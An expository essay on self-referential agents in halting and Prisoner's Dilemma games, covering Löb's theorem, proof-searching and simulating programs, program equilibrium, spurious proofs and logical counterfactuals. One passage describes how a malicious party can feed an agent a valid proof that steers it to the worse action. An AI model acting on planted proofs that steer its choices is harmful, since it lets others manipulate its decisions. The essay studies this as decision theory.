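The view is less helpful when an agent has to work out the table during its run. The agent receives two texts and has to discover that some cells are impossible. This may be hard if the companion's text is a heavily rewritten version of the agent's own, and no method works for every rewriting. The table also lists payments for both halting and running on, although the agent's code permits only one of these actions. The view does not explain what the payment for the other action means for an agent that already has its code.

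The agent's reasoning is also part of the run that the table describes. In an ordinary decision problem, someone can work out the best option before acting, and the time spent thinking need not change the options. In the matching game, an agent that never finishes thinking runs forever and so receives 1. The program that watches its own run and halts if that run halts is such an agent. Its code is consistent with the table, but it never receives the 10.

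## How simulation, proof search and random stopping lead to different outcomes

An agent in the 10/1/0 matching game can make its halting depend on what it finds out about its own run. The program that watches its own run earns only 1 this way, but other ways of finding out lead to 10. These three agents all have their own code but use it differently:

```
Simulator:
    run this agent's code on this game
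    if that run halts, halt

Proof searcher:
    for each text p, shortest first:
        if p is a proof that this agent halts, halt

Grounded simulator:
    with probability ε, halt
    otherwise run this agent's code on this game
    if that run halts, halt
```

### Running a copy of oneself

Like Fenner's program that only runs itself, the simulator never halts. Each run waits for the one it started, so none reaches the line that would let it halt, and the agent earns 1. On a real computer, the unfinished runs would eventually fill the memory and the machine would stop with an error, but agents in halting games have unlimited memory.

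This outcome depends on how the simulator runs the copied code, as an original example shows. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, normally one instruction at a time. Suppose a programmer builds the simulator around an interpreter that works normally except that it halts immediately when given the simulator's own text. The recursion theorem makes it possible to include that text. The simulator calls the interpreter on this text, the interpreter halts, and the simulator then halts and earns 10. The interpreter is still correct despite the exception, because it halts on exactly those programs that halt, and this simulator is one of them.

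Logicians have found that some self-referential sentences are similarly sensitive to details. The simulator's rule resembles a truth-teller restricted to Σ1 statements, such as "this program halts". Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, note that whether arithmetic proves such a truth-teller, refutes it or does neither depends on technical details, such as how sentences are coded as numbers. The answer depends far less on such details, they note, for a sentence about its own provability, and the proof searcher relies on that answer.

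### Henkin's question and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. It can express statements about programs and proofs because numbers can encode them. For example, "PA proves A" is a statement of arithmetic, usually written □A.

In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a sentence that expresses its own provability in PA. Either answer seems possible at first, because the sentence is true if PA proves it and false if PA doesn't.

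Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that it depends on which formula expresses provability. He accepted any formula that PA can prove of exactly the provable sentences. Halbach and Visser present two examples that Henkin suggested. One formula means "x is provable, or x is this particular sentence", and the other means "x is provable, and x is not this particular sentence". If the particular sentence is the one that applies the formula to itself, PA proves it in the first case and refutes it in the second. Henkin objected in a review that such formulas don't really express provability. "Provable or equal to q" is a different proposition from "provable", even if both are true of the same sentences. (The interpreter with one exception uses the same trick.)

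Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that PA proves Henkin's sentence if the sentence uses the standard formula for provability. His first version covered only this sentence, and a referee suggested the general theorem. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. The formula □A → A means that if PA proves A, then A is true. PA can therefore prove this formula only for those A that it also proves, although most people believe it for every A. When A is "0 = 1", the formula amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves that 0 = 1.

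The proof uses three facts about provability:

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
3. PA proves that if □A, then □□A.

It also uses a sentence λ that PA proves equivalent to □λ → A. In words, λ is "if this sentence is provable, then A". The web page *Explaining Löb's theorem using Turing machines* describes a program that makes λ more concrete. Let M be the proof searcher and let A be "M halts". A helper program, N, searches for a proof of "if N halts, then M halts" and halts if it finds one. This conditional is λ, and □λ is then equivalent to "N halts". (The page uses the axioms of set theory instead of PA, which makes no difference here.)

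Löb's assumption is true of M, because PA can follow M's code. If there is a proof that M halts, M's search reaches it and M halts, so PA proves □A → A. The rest of the argument takes place inside PA:

| Line | Statement | Reason | Meaning for M and N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □λ | supposed | Suppose that N halts. |
| 2 | □□λ | line 1, fact 3 | PA proves that N halts. |
| 3 | □(□λ → A) | line 1, meaning of λ, facts 1 and 2 | PA proves that if N halts, M halts. |
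| 4 | □A | lines 2 and 3, fact 2 | PA proves that M halts. |
| 5 | A | line 4, □A → A | M finds that proof and halts. |
| 6 | □λ → A | lines 1 to 5 | If N halts, M halts. |
| 7 | λ | line 6, meaning of λ | This is the statement that N tries to prove. |
| 8 | □λ | line 7, fact 1 | N finds the proof in lines 1 to 7 and halts. |
| 9 | A | lines 6 and 8 | M halts. |

PA therefore proves that M halts. M checks every text in turn, so it reaches this proof after finitely many steps, halts and earns 10. The result doesn't require PA to be consistent, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that M halts.

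The proof searcher M does not get stuck like the simulator, because it checks all proofs, including the one in the table, which never traces M's run. A proof that M halts by tracing the search to its end would need a proof that M finds a proof, and so on, but this regress rules out only proofs of that kind.

Löb also used his method to derive a paradox in ordinary language. Let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A is true. But that is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The same argument proves any sentence A, and unlike the liar paradox, it doesn't use negation. PA avoids the paradox because line 5 requires □A → A, which PA can't prove for every A.

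### When a proof searcher runs on

Let G be an agent that searches for a proof in PA that it runs forever, and halts if and only if it finds one. Suppose G halts. Then PA proves that G runs forever. But G's run is finite, so writing out its steps gives a proof in PA that G halts, which makes PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, G runs forever and earns 1.

PA can't prove that G runs forever, because G would find the proof and halt. The statement "G runs forever" is thus a version of Gödel's sentence. In the lecture slides *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, Halbach (2021) summarises Gödel's first incompleteness theorem as the result that the sentence stating its own unprovability isn't provable. Halbach and Visser add that all such sentences are equivalent, within PA, to the consistency of PA. Anyone who accepts that PA is consistent can therefore predict that G runs forever, even though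 G never finds a proof of this.

An agent that looks for a proof that it halts can also run forever. (This example is original, but it adapts Henkin's second formula.) Suppose that the agent's checker accepts every valid proof except proofs that this agent halts. The agent then never halts. If PA is consistent, it contains no proof that the agent halts, so the exception never applies. The checker therefore sorts every text correctly, just like M's checker, but this agent earns 1. Löb's argument fails because PA cannot prove that the agent would halt if there were a proof that it halts. For the argument to work, the checker must be accurate, and PA must also be able to prove that the agent would act on the proof.

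### Stopping at random

The grounded simulator avoids an infinite regress because each run halts immediately with probability ε instead of starting another simulation. Once one run halts, the run that started it halts too, and so on back to the outermost run. The probability that the first n runs all start another simulation is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. The agent therefore halts with probability 1 and earns 10.

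The average number of levels is 1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε, which is 10 for ε = 0.1 and 100 for ε = 0.01. But for ε = 0.01, about 0.7% of runs go past 500 levels.

Each level of the grounded simulator needs fresh random bits. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* treats a randomised program as an ordinary program that receives an endless random string of bits as an extra input. If every level read the same string from the beginning, every level would do the same thing, so the agent would halt with probability ε and otherwise run forever.

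The running time can be much worse than the number of levels suggests. (The calculation is an original derivation.) Suppose that each run carries out the next one through an interpreter that needs c steps for every step of the interpreted program. A step at the second level then costs c steps of the outermost run, a step at the third costs c², and so on. Taking into account how likely the agent is to reach each level, the average running time is proportional to

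1 + (1 − ε)c + ((1 − ε)c)² + …

This sum is finite only if (1 − ε)c is less than 1. For ε = 0.1, c must be below about 1.11. If the interpreter takes two steps to simulate one, the agent halts with probability 1, but its average running time is infinite, because the length of long runs grows faster than their probability shrinks. The agent still earns 10, because there is no penalty for running time. If the agent instead calls itself as an ordinary subroutine, the average running time is finite, because steps at deeper levels then take no longer than others.

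In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Daniel Filan suggests that all this going back and forth is wasteful. Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies such programs, agrees and says that a compiler, which translates code before it runs, could recognise the pattern and draw the number of levels directly from the right distribution. It might then detect that the levels only pass the first result along unchanged. This optimisation would reduce the grounded simulator to an agent that just halts.

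The agent earns 10 because of what the programmer has it do when it doesn't call itself. If it instead kept running outright with probability ε and otherwise called itself, it would keep running with certainty and earn 1.

### Two programs that read each other's code

Researchers have mostly studied these methods in games between two programs, especially the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version Oesterheld uses, each player either adds 1 to their own payoff (defecting) or adds 3 to the other player's (cooperating). Defecting is better for a player whatever the other does, but each gets 3 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect.

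In Tennenholtz's model, players submit programs that can read each other's code. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. For instance, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. But both programs will defect if one of them contains an extra space.

A player could instead submit a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its action. If both players do this, the programs keep starting each other forever, like the simulator in the halting game. Searching for proofs avoids the loop. The program in Slepnev's 2010 puzzle searches for a proof that it returns 1, up to an enormous limit on proof length. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 if the search fails. Some early readers argued that it must return 0 because of an infinite regress.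 Slepnev replied that they had ruled out only one particular proof, and that the program would find another.

In the puzzle's harder version, two programs, A and B, each return 1 if they find a proof that both return the same value, and otherwise return 0. Slepnev concluded that both return 1, by much the same argument. If both found such a proof, both would return 1 and the proof's conclusion would be true, which is the condition Löb's theorem requires. A returns 0 against a program that always returns 0, because if it found a proof that the two values were equal, it would return 1 and make them different. The values are equal, but A can't prove this. LaVictoire, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, announced a joint paper that developed this approach using provability logic, and traced its origins to decision theory discussions on the forum LessWrong.

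Löb's original theorem sets no limit on proof length, but a program that has to act needs one. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses a bounded version. Suppose p[k] is a statement about a number k, and the proof system can prove, for all large k, that p[k] is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then the system proves p[k] for every k above some threshold.

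They apply this to two programs with opposite defaults. DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") defects only if it finds a proof, within the same limit, that its opponent defects. For large k, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other and two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD seems nicer because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. In each case, the proof that both programs search for exists, and finding it makes them act as it predicts. When they asked audiences totalling about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both would defect.

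A CUPOD that searches proofs of up to 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. Critch and colleagues conjecture that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but this is still an open problem. Trying all texts in order would take impossibly long in practice, but the theorem doesn't depend on the order. If both DUPOCs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second.

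The same contrast appears in the matching game with only one agent. (This application and the next are original derivations.) Suppose the agent searches for proofs of at most k characters, where k is large. If it runs on unless it finds a proof that it halts, it finds one, halts and earns 10. If it halts unless it finds a proof that it runs on, it finds one, runs on and earns 1, though it would have halted and earned 10 if the search had failed.

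A simulator also does better with a proof searcher as its companion than with another simulator. Two simulators that are each other's companions both run forever and earn 1. The proof searcher looks, without a length limit, for a proof that its companion halts, and halts if it finds one. If there is a proof that the simulator halts, the searcher finds it and halts, so the simulator, which is running the searcher, halts too. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the simulator halts. The searcher finds that proof, so both agents halt and earn 10.

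Random stopping also works in the two-player game. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise does what its opponent does against it. He compares it to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, two such programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld explains why the program also cooperates with a proof searcher that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This implication is easy to prove because the random program either cooperates outright or copies the searcher, so the searcher cooperates and the random program does too.

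Simulation works even on programs that are too complicated to prove anything about. But it is harder with three or more players, because each program has to simulate several others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that with two opponents, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below one half, that average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply forever.

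A single agent in the matching game can have the same problem. Suppose an agent halts with probability ε, and otherwise starts two runs of itself and halts only if both halt. Its total probability q of halting satisfies q = ε + (1 − ε)q². For ε below one half, the relevant solution is q = ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 for ε = 0.1. The agent then earns 2 on average, whereas the version that starts only one run earns 10. (This calculation is original.)

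Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by letting all the programs share one random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it removes at least one number from the start of the sequence and simulates all the programs, including itself, on the rest. The simulated programs have lower counts, so every chain of simulations ends at a program with a count of 0. A simulated program can't tell how many numbers were removed, so it can't detect that it is being simulated and act differently.

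These programs halt with probability 1 against each other. They also halt against a foreign program if it meets certain conditions:

- It never calls itself on the same opponents.
- When it calls the others on their usual opponents, it passes on the random sequence with at most a fixed number of entries removed from the start.
- It makes only finitely many such calls directly.
- It halts if all those calls halt.
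- It doesn't single out random sequences that have probability 0.

The last three conditions need to hold only with probability 1. The first condition excludes the plain simulator, which would call itself with the same sequence and never halt, whatever the others did.

Here too, programs that halt with probability 1 can have an infinite average running time. This happens if at least two of the programs have ε below one half, because the programs keep repeating the same simulations. Storing and reusing each result makes the average finite, provided the rules that turn simulated actions into a real one are quick to compute. The paper leaves payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, whereas the rules of a halting game define them.

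### Is the better outcome a choice or an accident?

None of the agents that reason only about their own run takes the payments into account. Suppose we swap the 10 and the 1, so that running on pays more:

| Agent | Behaviour | Payment if halting pays 10 | Payment if running on pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | runs on | 1 | 10 |
| Halts on a proof that it halts | halts | 10 | 1 |
| Halts on a proof that it runs on | runs on | 1 | 10 |
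| Halts unless it finds a short proof that it runs on | runs on | 1 | 10 |
| Grounded simulator | halts with probability 1 | 10 | 1 |

Every agent does the same thing in both games, so its success depends on whether the game rewards what its method produces. Oesterheld makes this point about proof-based programs in Filan's interview. If "cooperate" and "defect" were relabelled A and B, two programs that look for a proof of A would both do A, even if A were the worse outcome. Filan describes such a program as setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the programmer should choose one that leads to a good outcome.

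Looking for proofs of both behaviours doesn't remove the problem. Slepnev first considered a program that returns any number it can prove it returns. He didn't know what it would do and thought the answer might depend on how the proof checker worked. In the matching game, the result can depend on the order of the search (this too is an original derivation). If an agent first searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that it halts, and halts if it finds one, then for large k it halts. If it instead searches first for a proof that it runs on, and runs on if it finds one, then it runs on, so in both cases the agent does what it proved it would do.

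Still, it would be wrong to call the proof searcher's 10 a mere accident. Consider again the agent that halts on finding a proof that its companion halts. Every finite run can be written out as a proof in PA, so this agent halts whenever a separate companion does. If we assume that PA never proves that a program halts when it doesn't, the agent also runs on whenever the companion runs on. Here is how it compares with two simpler agents (the comparison is original):

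| Agent | Separate companion halts | Separate companion runs on | Companion is its own run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always halts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Runs the companion and halts if it halts | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Halts on a proof that the companion halts | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The proof searcher gets the best possible payment in every column, using one rule and without recognising its own code. When halting and running on would both be consistent with matching its companion, it halts, which this game rewards. That is a good reason for a programmer to pick the rule, but the programmer makes that choice, not the proof searcher.

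The programmer can also let the agent select between proof search and simulation after reading the payments. If the game pays more when both programs halt, the agent searches for a proof that its companion halts. If the game pays more when both run on, it runs its companion and halts if the companion halts. When the agent is its own companion, it halts in the first game and runs on in the second, so it earns 10 in both. Its behaviour varies with the payments, as we would expect of something that chooses. But its code and the game description together still determine what it does, so it could not have done anything else in either game.

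## What it means to have a choice when the code fixes the action

An agent that reads the payments before picking a method of reasoning can behave differently in different games, but in any single game its code permits only one behaviour. It is then unclear what the agent is comparing when it compares its options. The difficulty arises even without a companion. Suppose a game pays 10 for halting and 5 for running on, and consider four claims about an agent that plays it:

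1. The agent knows its own code and the game description.
2. The code and the description together fix whether the agent halts.
3. To choose, the agent has to compare what it would receive if it halted with what it would receive if it ran on.
4. One of these two behaviours contradicts the code.

Someone who took the stairs can ask what would have happened if she had taken the lift, and the world she imagines has the same arithmetic as ours. But whether a given program halts is a fact of arithmetic. If an agent's code makes it halt, supposing that the same code runs forever means supposing something logically impossible.

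Formal logic can't settle what would happen if an agent took an action its code rules out, because anything follows from a contradiction. Its "if … then", the material conditional, is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. For an agent that halts, "if this agent keeps running, it receives 5" is therefore true, but so is "if this agent keeps running, it receives a million".

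### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theorists have two standard accounts of what would happen if an agent took a given option. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that neither works for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent values an action by the payoff it expects, given that it takes the action. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. An agent that has worked out from its code that it halts assigns a probability of 0 to running on. The probability that it runs on and receives 5 is also 0, so the probability of receiving 5 given that it runs on is 0/0, and the value of running on is undefined.

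A little uncertainty removes the zero but can put a misleading number in its place. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes this action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum for a reset. Similarly, an agent in the 10/5 game might be nearly sure that it keeps running unless a hardware fault stops it. If it counts a faulty machine as a loss of 8, it values halting at only 2 and prefers the 5 for running on.

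Under causal decision theory, the agent asks what its action would cause. In the usual formal version, it draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links leading into its own action, sets the action and follows the consequences. Its beliefs about what it will do therefore don't affect the result, and in the 10/5 game it correctly finds that halting yields 10 and running on yields 5. But someone has to supply a graph in which the action is a single node. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors but no such node. Running on is especially hard to represent this way because it doesn't happen at any particular step.

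Causal theory has more trouble if the companion is a second run of the same code. The two runs don't affect each other, so the agent treats the companion's behaviour as settled. (The following calculation is original.) In the 10/1/0 matching game, if the companion halts with probability p, halting is worth 10p and running on is worth 1 − p, so halting is better when p is above 1/11. But an agent that has worked out what its code does knows whether p is 1 or 0. If the code halts, p is 1 and halting is better, and if it runs on, p is 0 and running on is better by 1 to 0. Under causal theory, whatever the code already does is therefore the better choice, even when that earns 1 and halting would have earned 10.

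Soares and Fallenstein trace this kind of failure to links that are logical but not causal. The two runs can't have different outputs, even though neither influences the other. Dai's updateless decision theory accounts for such links by supposing that the algorithm's output changes everywhere it runs, but it still needs a way to work out what would follow from an output the algorithm doesn't produce.

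### Slepnev's agent

Vladimir Slepnev's 2010 post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a world program that calls an agent program and returns a payoff. The agent has the code of both programs. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns A, the world returns U". When the search ends, it picks the largest U it has found and returns the corresponding A. In Newcomb's problem, the two statements it needs have easy proofs that don't use the agent's code.

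The method also works in the 10/5 game. The payment rule alone yields short proofs of "if this agent halts, it receives 10" and "if this agent runs on, it receives 5", so the agent halts. The statement about running on then has a false premise, but this doesn't mislead the agent. If the search had also found a proof that running on pays 100, the agent would have run on and received 5, so the proof system would have proved a false statement. The search can't find such a proof if the system proves only true statements.

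The agent's run is finite, so PA proves that it halts, and from this PA can prove that running on yields any payoff one likes. But a proof that writes out the whole run has to include the search, so it exceeds the search's limit on proof length. The agent therefore acts before it could find out which of its two statements has the false premise.

Readers of the post noticed that this establishes little about the option not taken. The argument shows that the agent correctly predicts the payoff of its chosen action. It shows that the agent would have received 5 for running on only in the sense that a proof of this exists. One reader also showed that an agent can choose badly even when its beliefs about its options are true. For example, a world might return 1000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent might consult a source of probabilities instead of proofs. The source assigns probabilities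 close to 1 to the statements "if the agent takes action 1, it receives 1" and "if the agent takes action 2, it receives 5", so the agent takes action 2 and receives 5. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false, but the agent receives 995 less than it could have. Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" could mislead an agent in this way without ever favouring a false statement.

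### Five-and-ten, and a version with halting

Proofs can mislead an agent too. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it searches for proofs long enough, it takes the five.

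The following agent does the same in the 10/5 game (the adaptation to halting is original):

```
for each text p of at most k characters:
    if p proves "running on pays x and halting pays y", with x > y:
        run on
halt
```

The agent can still end up running on, even though running on doesn't pay more. Let P be the statement "if this agent runs on, it receives 5, and if it halts, it receives 0", and suppose that P has a proof of at most k characters. The search then finds that proof, or an earlier one that also favours running on, and the agent runs on. It receives 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because its premise, that the agent halts, is false. P is therefore true if it has a proof of at most k characters, and PA can prove this. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, P has such a proof once k is large enough, so the agent runs on and receives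 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no error. PA also proves from the payment rule that halting pays 10. If halting pays both 0 and 10, the agent doesn't halt, which is correct. Having a proof that halting pays 0 keeps the agent from halting, which makes the proof's conclusion true.

A more trustworthy proof system wouldn't help, because this one proved nothing false. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), whose results were checked with the proof assistant Lean, distinguishes two cases. If a hypothesis is false, a sound system, which proves only truths, can't find a proof of it, however long it searches. But when DUPOC, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, plays against itself, the hypothesis is true only if the search succeeds. Soundness then doesn't determine the outcome. Whether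 the statement P is true depends on the five-and-ten agent's search in the same way.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged their example slightly by making the agent take the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof that assigns a payoff to each action, then take the action with the higher payoff. This agent's choice depends on the order in which it searches through proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it finds the straightforward one and takes the ten.

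They add that this protection disappears when the world is hard to predict. To adapt the point to halting, suppose that halting yields 10 if a certain program prints 1 after a trillion steps and 0 otherwise, and that the program does print 1. A genuine proof that halting yields 10 may have to follow all trillion steps. A spurious proof that halting yields 0 doesn't need to involve that program, since it only has to show that the agent doesn't halt, so the agent may find it first.

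Someone else can also control the order. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first raising the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works the problem out for itself. Someone malicious can give it a valid proof in favour of the worse action. Checking the proof doesn't protect the agent, because the agent makes the conclusion true by acting on it.

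Demski and Garrabrant think that an agent often can't protect itself just by doubting its own behaviour, since an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the cases where it does. They have more hope for exploration, in which the agent actually takes each action now and then, unpredictably even to itself, and learns from the results. But a random action can have different results from a consistent policy. In their example, an employer who can read a security guard's code might overlook one random theft but would never hire a guard who steals as a matter of policy. Exploration has a more basic problem in a halting game, where an agent can't try running forever and then learn from the outcome, because the trial never ends.

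A commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* (2018) suggested that the agent keep an infinitesimal chance of each action and disregard any proof about what it will do. Garrabrant replied with an example in which twins with the same code each choose five or ten, and both get nothing if their choices differ. A twin that disregards proofs about itself can still prove, by Löb's theorem, that the other twin takes the five, so taking the ten pays nothing. It can also prove that the two always act alike, which favours the ten. If it takes the five whenever its proofs conflict, that rule makes the proof about the other twin succeed. The commenter answered that both twins would keep the infinitesimal chance, so neither could prove with certainty what the other does. This matters for halting games because the agent's companion can be a second run of its code, and a spurious proof about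 that run can mislead the agent as much as one about its own.

### Doing whatever one is proved not to do

Spurious proofs work by establishing that the agent won't take some action. An agent can block them by taking any action it proves it won't take. Vladimir Nesov recalls stating the rule in 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. He built the rule into a model that he worked out with Nesov and published that year as *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

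Their agent can consult a halting oracle. A program that searches for a proof halts exactly when the proof exists, so the oracle can also report what a proof system S proves. The agent works as follows:

1. If S proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that S proves to follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

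In the 10/5 game, S proves from the payment rule that halting pays 10 and running on pays 5. If S also proved that halting pays 0, it would prove that the agent doesn't halt. Step 1 would then make the agent halt, so S would have proved a falsehood. So if S proves only truths, the only payoff it assigns to each action is the one set by the rule, regardless of the search order. The agent therefore halts and earns 10.

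PA can prove that an ordinary program halts whenever it does, but S can't prove that this agent halts, because the agent's run includes answers from the oracle that certain proofs don't exist. An inconsistent system proves everything, so confirming even one such answer would amount to S proving its own consistency. According to Slepnev, the oracle puts the agent's determinism just beyond what the formal system can prove.

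No ordinary program has such an oracle, and replacing it with an unlimited proof search changes the outcome in halting games. (The rest of this analysis is original.) Suppose the agent carries out step 1 by searching all proofs in PA for one that it halts or one that it runs on. If it found either, it would do the opposite, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA proves only truths, the search finds nothing and never ends. The agent therefore never reaches step 2, runs on and earns 5. In Newcomb's problem an agent stuck in its search fails to answer, but in a halting game running on is one of the two moves, so a rule meant to keep both options open ends up fixing which one the agent takes.

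A limit on proof length avoids this. The agent searches proofs of up to k characters in step 1 and somewhat shorter ones in step 2. As before, step 1 finds nothing, but now it ends. Suppose that step 2 then found a proof that halting yields 0. Combining it with the short proof that halting yields 10 would prove that the agent doesn't halt. If the gap between the two limits is large enough to fit the short proof and the lines joining the two, step 1 would already have found this combined proof. Step 2 therefore finds only the true payoffs, and the agent halts and gets 10.

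The agent's run is now finite and uses no oracle, so PA proves that it halts, but only with proofs of more than k characters. The gap between the limits also has to grow with the length of the honest proof. If that proof must trace another program through a trillion steps, a gap of a few thousand characters gives no protection. This supports Slepnev's complaint that a length limit is an arbitrary constant that nobody can derive from the world program alone. With the oracle, he gets a cleaner standard, under which the agent takes whichever action S proves to be best, if there is one.

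Soares and Fallenstein describe an oracle-based procedure that needs no separate rule against self-prediction. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, it looks for an option that provably leads to that outcome, and it picks the first one it finds. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some option, PA would also prove that this option leads to the best outcome, which would lead the agent to take it.

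This works when the procedure evaluates options for the agent running it, but it can go wrong when applied to another program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low" in a world where High yields 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that outputting "Medium" would yield 3, and the procedure may return Medium as the program's best option. Similarly, in the 10/5 game, PA proves that an agent that always halts never runs on, and therefore that running on would yield 10. If the procedure tries running on first, it returns running on as that agent's best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to say what would happen if such a program chose differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

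### Whether the untaken option has a real consequence

A constant agent that halts seems to have passed up 5, even if PA can prove little about it. On one view, it did pass up 5, because "if it had run on, it would have received 5" is true and "if it had run on, it would have received a million" is false, even though its code guarantees that it halts. Researchers call such statements logical counterfactuals. With a theory of them, we could distinguish legitimate proofs from spurious ones directly, without having to keep the agent ignorant.

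Soares and Fallenstein favour looking for such a theory, but report that no satisfactory one exists and that the question may not be meaningful. If we suppose that an algorithm gives an output it doesn't give, some laws of logic have to fail, and the theory must specify which ones and what else changes. The output of an exact copy should presumably change too. It is less clear what to suppose about a program that contains no reference to the agent but often behaves like it, perhaps because it uses an imperfect model of the agent.

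The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless theory. Agents that follow functional decision theory suppose that a mathematical function returns something other than its actual value, and Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute probabilities under that supposition.

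Proof length once looked like a promising test for silly conditionals. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed calling "if P then Q" silly when its shortest proof works by refuting P or by proving Q outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such criterion by changing the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges a related conjecture of Garrabrant's with a game. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

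PA proves that action 1 leads to 0, even though PA is presumably consistent and action 1 would therefore seem to lead to 10. The following derivation is reconstructed from the two programs. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 leads to 10. PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, because the proof that the agent relied on can be checked in PA. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the payoff is 0. Unlike in the five-and-ten case, where PA could prove that the agent doesn't take the better option, PA can't prove here that the agent avoids action 1, since that too would amount to proving its own consistency. So even a conditional whose premise PA can't refute may be wrong about what the option would have paid.

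In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor concludes that the search for a theory of logical counterfactuals is misguided, because any reasoning about an incoherent world reaches a contradiction if it goes on long enough. Her first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened. While the agent doesn't yet know which action it will take, it can use whatever conditionals it can establish. Once it knows its action, the conditionals about the other actions become empty.

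This view fits Slepnev's agent well, because the agent stops searching before it could prove what it does. But it makes judgements of a decision depend on who makes them. Someone who already knows that an agent halts can prove anything about what would happen if it ran on, and so can't use the same conditionals to judge whether halting was wise. Taylor regards this relativism as the view's main defect, and it also explains why Soares and Fallenstein's procedure gives bad advice about constant agents. Spurious proofs also remain a danger, because an agent may become sure of its action before taking it.

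Programs that don't compare payoffs avoid the problem because they don't need to evaluate actions they don't take. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents one such program, FairBot, which is a close relative of DUPOC.

### Choosing before learning the code

If knowing its own code makes one option impossible, an agent could choose without using that knowledge. Soares and Fallenstein call this general idea policy selection. A policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. The agent chooses the best policy as if it had observed nothing, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has observed. Treating the source code as one more observation extends the idea to halting games. Before the code is fixed, an agent that halts and an agent that runs forever are both possible, and the agent that halts earns more in the 10/5 game.

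A running program can imitate this choice. One reader of Slepnev's 2010 post described a simple method in which the agent replaces every call to itself in the world program with a constant, runs the result for each constant, and returns the constant that does best. In a halting game, the agent would put "halts" and then "runs on" into the payment rule and compare the payments. This method requires no facts about the agent's own behaviour, and spurious proofs can't affect it.

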